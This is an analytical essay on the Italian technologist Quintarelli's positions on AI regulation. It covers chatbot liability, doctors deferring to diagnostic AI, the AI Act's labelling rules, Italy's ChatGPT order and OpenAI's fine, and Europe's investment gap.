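In December 2025 Quintarelli took a firmer line on the makers of chatbots used for mental health support. After reading that many teenagers use chatbots this way, he wrote that if people really must do so, the makers should take on the same burdens and honours as professionals in the field, though he added in brackets that they wouldn't.

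An Italian psychologist must have a degree, be on a professional register and keep patients' information confidential, and can lose the right to practise. A company can't take the qualifying exam, but legislators could impose equivalent obligations on it, such as keeping information confidential, referring people in crisis to a human, and paying compensation for negligent advice.

It is hard to decide whom the duty covers. A researcher quoted in the article Quintarelli shared said that people were using ChatGPT for mental health support, which it was not designed for. The AI Act's high-risk rules depend largely on the provider's intended purpose, so the maker of a general chatbot can stay outside them by not offering therapy. Quintarelli's demand makes sense only if the duty depends on how people actually use the product. Product liability is closer to his view because it takes account of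 any use the maker could reasonably foresee, and after reports like this one, no maker could say it did not expect such use. But according to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot's bad advice is faulty software or wrong information.

His position also seems to have moved since the remark about Excel, but the cases differ. Company directors are supposed to understand a spreadsheet and answer for their own decision, whereas a fifteen-year-old alone with a chatbot has no such person to rely on. The limit he backed on chatbots' memory of minors is a more modest safeguard and doesn't require anyone to define therapy. In a message of 14 November 2025, Quintarelli shared a letter by the deputy Giulia Pastorella, who was proposing the limit with Senator Lombardo as an amendment to a bill on protecting minors online. Another member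 of the list asked why only minors should have this protection.

### The doctor who is afraid to disagree

Putting a competent person in between creates another problem, which Quintarelli explained to De Petra in 2023. A doctor may disagree with an AI system's diagnosis. If the patient dies, a doctor who followed the system can say that it had confirmed the diagnosis, while a doctor who overruled it will be blamed for persisting against its advice. So even a confident doctor has a reason to give in. This differs slightly from automation bias, the usual name for deferring to a machine, because the doctor may trust the system very little and still find it safer to agree.

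His remedy was to design the system to reverse its own prediction occasionally, at random. The machine could still do 90% of the work, he said, but the doctor would know that its prediction might be false and would have to make a real decision.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the machine gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. If the designer reverses 5% of the answers at random, this spoils 47.5 right answers and corrects 2.5 wrong ones on average, so the doctors see 95 errors instead of 50. If they caught 20% of the original 50 errors, they missed 40. To miss no more than 40 of the 95, they must catch at least 55, or about 58%. More generally, if the machine's error rate is *e* and the designer reverses a share *r* of the answers, the doctors see errors at a rate of *e* + *r*(1 − 2*e*).

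| Machine's accuracy | Share reversed | Errors shown per 1,000 | Share doctors must catch to do no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 50 | 20% |
| 95% | 1% | 59 | 32% |
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 58% |
| 95% | 10% | 140 | 71% |
| 99% | 5% | 59 | 86% |

The last row is the worst for the proposal. The better the machine, the more harm the reversals do, and doctors will be most tempted to follow very good machines. The table's assumption that doctors never overturn a right answer also favors the proposal, since suspicious doctors surely would.

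The reversals might not even remove the fear of blame. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and if the logs show which answers the machine had reversed, a lawyer can check whether the answer a doctor overruled was genuine. In the great majority of cases it will have been, and the doctor will be as open to blame as before. The maker would also face legal problems, because the Act requires appropriate accuracy from high-risk systems, and a company that deliberately issues false diagnoses would struggle to convince a court that its product was not defective.

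Airport security uses a safer version of this idea. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that the weapon was fake before anyone acts on it. A hospital could similarly show a doctor a false answer, wait for a decision, and then, before treatment starts, tell the doctor that the answer had been reversed. This would preserve most of the alertness without harming the patient.

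Another option is to address the blame directly. Quintarelli and colleagues ask whether a doctor who rejects a machine's recommendation and turns out to be wrong should be liable, and acknowledge that there is no easy answer. They recommend settling responsibilities before a system goes into use. If a hospital and its insurer agreed to judge doctors on the reasons they recorded at the time, doctors would be less afraid to overrule the machine, and nobody would have to falsify anything. The Act requires only that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias, which does little for a doctor who is already aware of it but worries about being sued.

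### Labels and publishers

A reader of machine-written text has less information to judge it by than the doctor has, and for such text the Act relies mostly on disclosure. Article 50 requires notices for chatbots, unless it is obvious that one is dealing with a machine, and for deepfakes, with lighter rules for art and satire. It also sets two duties that matter for text. Providers of systems that generate text, sound or pictures must mark the output so that software can detect that it is machine-generated. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say that a machine produced it.

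Makers of general-purpose models show their full technical documentation, which covers, for example, design and energy use, only to the authorities and only on request. The public sees just the summary of the training content. Readers can't use either one to determine whether a particular paragraph is true.

Of the texts that carry Quintarelli's name, the ethics paper has the clearest statement on disclosure. It says people should always be able to know whether the other party is artificial, what its purposes are and what it can do. It also says that anyone whose life could be seriously affected by a decision should be able to ask for a human to handle it entirely. Mazzini defends the chatbot rule on similar grounds, as a matter of human dignity and agency. The paper goes further than Article 50, since the Act doesn't require a chatbot's provider to explain what the chatbot is for.

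In 2023 Quintarelli predicted that readers who can't tell true from false will go by who is publishing. This suggests that labels on AI-generated text will matter less than their supporters hope. A label shows how a text was made, not whether it is true, so even an accurate weather report may carry one if a machine wrote it. Lies written by people carry no label, and propagandists who use AI are unlikely to add one. Hidden marks in text are also easy to lose, because a few sentences have little room for a signal and anyone can rephrase them.

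The legislators seem to have partly agreed with him. The duty to label text on public matters does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For such text, a named person or company that can be held to account takes the place of the label, which is very close to his idea of the publication as a certificate.

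The certificate's value depends on what happens when the publisher is wrong, and product liability gives readers little protection. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper whose health column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

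## Large foreign platforms and Europe's position

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by switching ChatGPT off there. According to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the case began with a software bug that had shown ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats ten days before the order. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them Italian. The authority then objected more broadly that OpenAI had given no legal ground for training its models on personal data, that it didn't check whether users were children, and that some of what ChatGPT produced about real people was false.

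A podcast by Walter Vannini had reported that ChatGPT listed Quintarelli as a member of various things he had nothing to do with and, after several corrections, produced an apology and a statement that he was dead. "The news is exaggerated," Quintarelli told the Nexa list on 2 April, and he asked whether he could demand a correction. Roberto Dolci replied that ChatGPT has no database with an entry for Quintarelli, only matrices of numbers, so a human would have to patch the answer. Quintarelli said the process didn't concern him. He argued that information about a person is still data after a company has compressed it, with losses, and spread it across a matrix. Since companies could evidently correct the output, he thought the law should help determine when they do so.

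Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa who signed as Beppe (2023), objected in *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy* that this was a matter for defamation law. He wrote that ChatGPT used no personal data beyond sign-up details, which didn't go into the model, and that whoever spread a false answer was responsible for it. Quintarelli thought the person who spread it and whoever generated it were probably both responsible. Attardi was wrong about the data. OpenAI later told the Garante that it could not exclude personal information from training because the model needed it to learn how language works.

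### The retraining sum

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend its order if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of them by the end of the month. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) notes that OpenAI had already offered to cooperate. According to Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the company had to publish a clear privacy notice, ask users their age and run an information campaign. It also had to let people, including non-users, object to the use of their data and have false statements about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible.

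Guido Vetere, another member of the list, doubted that Google and Microsoft would change their plans because of an ultimatum from the Italian authority. On 13 April Quintarelli replied with a cost estimate, which Beppe (2023) quoted beneath his own reply in *ChatGPT*. In his example, the Garante gives companies 60 days, rather than 30, to honour an opt-out, and they must retrain the model without that person's data. A company would then train six times a year. If it already trains twice a year, the four extra trainings would cost 80 million, assuming 20 million each. Quintarelli called this a trifle and asked whether anyone would give up their Italian revenue over it.

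He didn't work out the 30-day case, which is considerably more expensive. The last column below uses a higher price because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that same month that GPT-4 had cost more than 100 million dollars to train.

| Time allowed | Trainings a year | Extra trainings | Extra cost at 20 million each | Extra cost at 100 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6 | 4 | 80 million | 400 million |
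| 30 days | 12 | 10 | 200 million | 1 billion |

For Google or Microsoft, the companies Vetere had named, 80 million a year really was a trivial sum. It was less clearly trivial for OpenAI. ChatGPT Plus had been on sale for ten weeks, and at 20 dollars a month it would need about 333,000 subscribers to bring in 80 million dollars a year. That was a lot to expect from Italy alone, but Quintarelli had started from the premise that the rules were European, and 333,000 people is about one in 1,350 EU residents.

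Vetere replied that separating people's data would be a bigger difficulty than money. Somebody would have to remove from terabytes of text everything that might concern a Mario Rossi who had opted out, while keeping whatever concerned another Mario Rossi who had opted in. Even then, the model could generate false stories about a Mario Rossi by analogy with similar people. This is a strong objection, because the falsehoods Quintarelli complained of came largely from the model's lack of information about him, and removing the little it had could make them worse.

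Attardi thought asking for a halt to language models was almost more sensible than regulating them with so little understanding of how they work, though he called stopping progress obscurantist. He wanted public money for research. He wrote that with atomic energy, countries had signed treaties against the spread of weapons and had also built CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. But because his example includes the treaties, it supports regulating the technology while also funding research, which is roughly what Giacomo Tesio told him the next day.

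OpenAI chose to comply. On 28 April it told the Garante that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT came back that afternoon, according to VareseNews' *ChatGpt nuovamente attiva in Italia* (2023). IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions a new form that let EU citizens refuse the use of their data for training. The compliance was partial, since on correcting false statements OpenAI said only that it was still looking into this and that people could write in.

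None of the nine conditions required a person's information to be removed from a trained model within 30 or 60 days, so nobody had to pay for the extra training runs. In November 2023 OpenAI described a cheaper method. The company corrected errors where it could, for example with fine-tuning (a short additional round of training), and where that wasn't enough it blocked the person's information from the output altogether.

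Quintarelli was right that a large company would rather accept such rules than lose the market, and that it could correct outputs. He overestimated the cost because he assumed a much more thorough remedy than the Garante demanded. The difficulty Vetere raised remains, since blocking an output hides a person's data without removing it from the model.

### Two fines

The Garante continued its investigation, and on 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported the data breach to the Garante and had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before the training began.

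A judge in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Under EU data protection law, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority recognised it on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have passed the whole case to Dublin because it had not yet taken a final decision. The judge therefore did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

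The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as "one fine, zero survivors". That record is a good example of the weak enforcement Quintarelli conceded in 2023, though the problem here was which authority should enforce the law.

Quintarelli raised the separate problem of the size of fines on 5 December 2025, when the Commission fined Elon Musk's network X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act. The Commission objected to X's misleading blue check mark, its opaque advertisement archive and its refusal to give researchers public data. Quintarelli wrote that the fine was 0.0003% of Musk's wealth. He compared it with Musk's wealth because he considers X a political amusement for Musk and not a business. If X were a business, he added, the fine would hurt as much as a 1,440-euro fine hurts someone earning 30,000 euros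 a year.

The first percentage is too low by a factor of 100. If 120 million euros were 0.0003% of Musk's fortune, he would own 40 trillion euros, more than twice what the EU produces in a year. Quintarelli probably divided 120 million by about 400 billion, a realistic estimate of Musk's wealth at the time, got 0.0003, and added a percent sign. His point still holds with the correct figure of 0.03%, which is equivalent to 30 euros for somebody who owns 100,000.

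In the second comparison, the fine is 4.8% of X's yearly turnover, which implies a turnover of 2.5 billion euros. That is plausible, and it makes the fine look much less timid, because the Digital Services Act caps fines at 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover. On Quintarelli's numbers, the Commission could have fined X at most 150 million euros. A fine large enough for Musk to notice would require a law that takes the owner's wealth into account.

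### The dispute with Draghi

That same week Quintarelli defended the AI Act against Draghi, the former prime minister. In September 2025 Draghi had called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules because of legal uncertainty, according to MLex's *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, 'radical simplification' of GDPR*. In a speech at the Politecnico di Milano on 1 December, he warned that Europe risks stagnation if it doesn't invest in AI (Tremolada, 2025, *Draghi*). He also argued that regulators of a general-purpose technology have to weigh its risks and benefits before they know the facts. Prima Pagina News (2025) quotes him as rejecting both letting a technology spread without control, as happened with social media, and blocking its benefits before they can appear.

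Quintarelli wrote that Draghi wanted to cancel the AI Act, but Draghi had asked only for a pause in one part of it. The Digital Omnibus later granted most of that pause. Quintarelli also said he would like to ask Draghi for examples of the harm the law does, and doubted that Draghi knew what was in it.

Quintarelli wrote that an absence of rules benefits the biggest companies, which are not European because Americans invest twenty times as much. He argued that Europe's problem is capital. OpenAI had just bought a Polish company for about 500 million, which he took as proof that Europeans can build good technology under European rules and then sell it to whoever has the most money. He also noted that American states were passing similar laws. He cited California's AI law, and three days later cited rules on AI at work in California, New York, Illinois and Colorado.

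The third argument is sound but incomplete. Americans do want some of these protections, and Congress had refused to take them away. PYMNTS reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Semafor reports that House Republicans then failed to attach one to the defence bill. But six days after Quintarelli celebrated this, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Colorado's law, the closest to the AI Act's high-risk rules, had also been delayed. The CHRO Association, a group for heads of personnel, described it as due to take effect "later this year, pending further negotiations". California's law on the most advanced models applies its heavier duties only to developers with revenue above 500 million dollars, so it burdens a start-up there much less than the AI Act burdens a European start-up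 selling hiring software.

The first argument is also weak on this point, because rules can favour large firms too. Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a firm's size. If the paperwork for one product costs 200,000 euros (an invented figure), that is a tenth of revenue for a company with sales of 2 million euros and 0.0002% for one with sales of 100 billion. Something like this happened after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their number of outside technology suppliers by about 15%, and that smaller suppliers lost more than Google did.

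Unclear rules add to the advantage of large companies, which can pay lawyers to interpret them. Capacci and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the AI Act reads less like a regulation than like a law that leaves the details to be settled later. Il Sole 24 Ore reports a fear that small firms and start-ups will come to see the Act as an excessive burden, as they did with data protection rules. This is evidence of a perception, and nobody can yet measure the cost of the Act's high-risk duties because they don't apply until December 2027.

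Quintarelli's argument is much stronger for rules that bind only the largest firms, such as competition law and the Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Meta for barring other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp's tool for businesses, and Quintarelli commented that Mark Zuckerberg treats users as his own property. A small European chatbot maker has good reason to want competition law enforced in that case, and might reasonably and consistently want the rules on hiring software postponed.

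The evidence mostly supports Quintarelli's view on capital. Il Sole 24 Ore names the shortage of private investment, dependence on foreign cloud services and chips, and fragmentation as the real obstacles to Europe's autonomy. The European Court of Auditors' *Le ambizioni dell'UE in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024) describes larger and better-targeted investment as essential in its title. The Polish sale is weaker evidence, because one company's success doesn't show how many others the rules discouraged. Investors also dislike legal uncertainty, so the problem Draghi describes may be one cause of the shortage of capital that concerns Quintarelli.

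### A "CERN", savings and servers

Quintarelli has proposed three remedies, none of which requires weakening the Act. The oldest is a European "CERN for artificial intelligence". Writing with De Petra in April 2023, he said that language models need more computing power than any Italian company can provide, and that Europe should therefore supply companies with data and computing power. His proposal resembles a public utility. Attardi also invoked CERN that month, but he had in mind scientists studying the technology.

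The EU has since taken steps in this direction. In February 2025, QuotidianoPiù (2025) counted seven AI centres, one of them in Bologna, that pool computing, data analysis and skills, with five more to follow. The InvestAI initiative, announced the same month, is meant to mobilise 200 billion euros, according to Euregio. However, a laboratory with CERN's budget could not train models to compete with Microsoft's. Microsoft alone plans about 170 billion dollars of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026), and CERN's yearly budget is around 1% of that.

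Europe may not need to match the largest models. Vetere pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 handles about twenty languages and almost every subject, and that a user who doesn't need to discuss theoretical philosophy in Korean could manage with a much smaller model. He wanted the EU to support this approach. Quintarelli's admiration for DeepSeek's economical approach suggests a similar view.

The second remedy is to let banks, insurers and pension funds invest in innovation, which Quintarelli said would really change Europe. He would benefit from this as a partner in a venture capital fund, but his own 2023 interview gives a stronger reason for caution. In it, he described a letter in which a large pension fund told a Silicon Valley company to cut a set percentage of its staff, and he said many start-ups had made it their business to sell themselves to the next investor instead of selling products.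 More capital would bring some of these practices to Europe.

A lack of capital is not always the obstacle, because leading companies can usually raise money. On 5 December 2025 Quintarelli expressed regret that Luxottica, the Italian glasses maker he called a European champion, had partnered with Meta when it could have built an open platform on which anyone could develop applications for smart glasses.

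His third remedy concerns what governments buy. In 2023 he complained that Italy's education ministry had reassured schools about the privacy of American software by repeating the sellers' marketing. The French culture ministry, by contrast, was investing in open source software, and German ministries and states were banning certain tools from their offices to help German companies. He called the Italian attitude "inevitabilism". He returned to the subject in December 2025, after reading that the Paris region was replacing Microsoft's collaboration platform with one built on Nextcloud, a German open source product, for 550,000 students and staff. He wrote that Italian universities were shutting down their own mail servers and moving everything to Google and Microsoft.

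The figure comes from Nextcloud, which has a commercial interest in the story, and keeping half a million users is harder than signing them up. Munich, for example, moved its offices to Linux but voted in 2017 to return to Windows. Still, this is the only one of the three remedies that Italy could start without waiting for Brussels or investors, and a small supplier can earn revenue from a public contract without giving up a share of the company.

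### Whether the answers can pay for themselves

In 2023 Quintarelli doubted that language models could be a "sustainable and multibillion" business, and he did not expect a new company to put the existing ones in crisis.

OpenAI's results suggest that Quintarelli was plainly too pessimistic in doubting that a new player could build a "multibillion" business, but his doubt about whether it would be "sustainable" is still fair. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the company took in 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, it takes in the amount of the Garante's annulled fine in less than four hours. But its adjusted operating loss was 10.9 billion dollars, so it spent about 2.09 dollars for every dollar of revenue. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly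 stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026) put annualised revenue at about 50 billion dollars at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

Quintarelli had put the question more precisely on 8 December 2025. Serving one more reader costs a website almost nothing, so a tiny amount of advertising pays for it. A language model has to compute each answer, which costs money. If a company gives *N* answers a year, earns *r* on each, spends *c* on each and has fixed costs *F*, such as training the next model, its profit is *N*(*r* − *c*) − *F*. Growth raises profit when *c* is near zero, but deepens the loss when *c* is larger than *r*. OpenAI's total loss includes research and training, so it can't be used to tell which situation the company is in.

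Estimates of *c* have varied widely. In April 2023, Dolci wrote on the Nexa list that one question cost 22 cents, but he gave no source. At that cost, advertising would have to bring in 220 dollars per thousand answers. A few months earlier, Altman had said that an entire chat cost less than ten cents. Quintarelli expected better techniques, including DeepSeek's, and specialised chips to lower the cost, but he wasn't sure it would fall enough.

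Quintarelli wrote that chatbots will either remain free and live on advertising, as most of the internet has, or become mainly a product for businesses. He compared the second outcome with web servers, which sold for a million dollars in 1995 and then had to compete with free ones. Companies would then make money by adapting models to particular clients, and data centre owners would have to recover their large investments by renting out computing power. This would suit Europe better, since many small firms can adapt models close to their customers.

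In August 2026 OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to users of its free plans in 31 European countries, after six months of tests in the United States, according to Adnkronos' *ChatGPT Ads arriva in Europa* (2026). Advertisers generally pay more to reach a particular kind of person, and a company that keeps its users' conversations knows more about them than most companies do. In November 2023 OpenAI had assured the Garante that it used no personal data for profiling or advertising.
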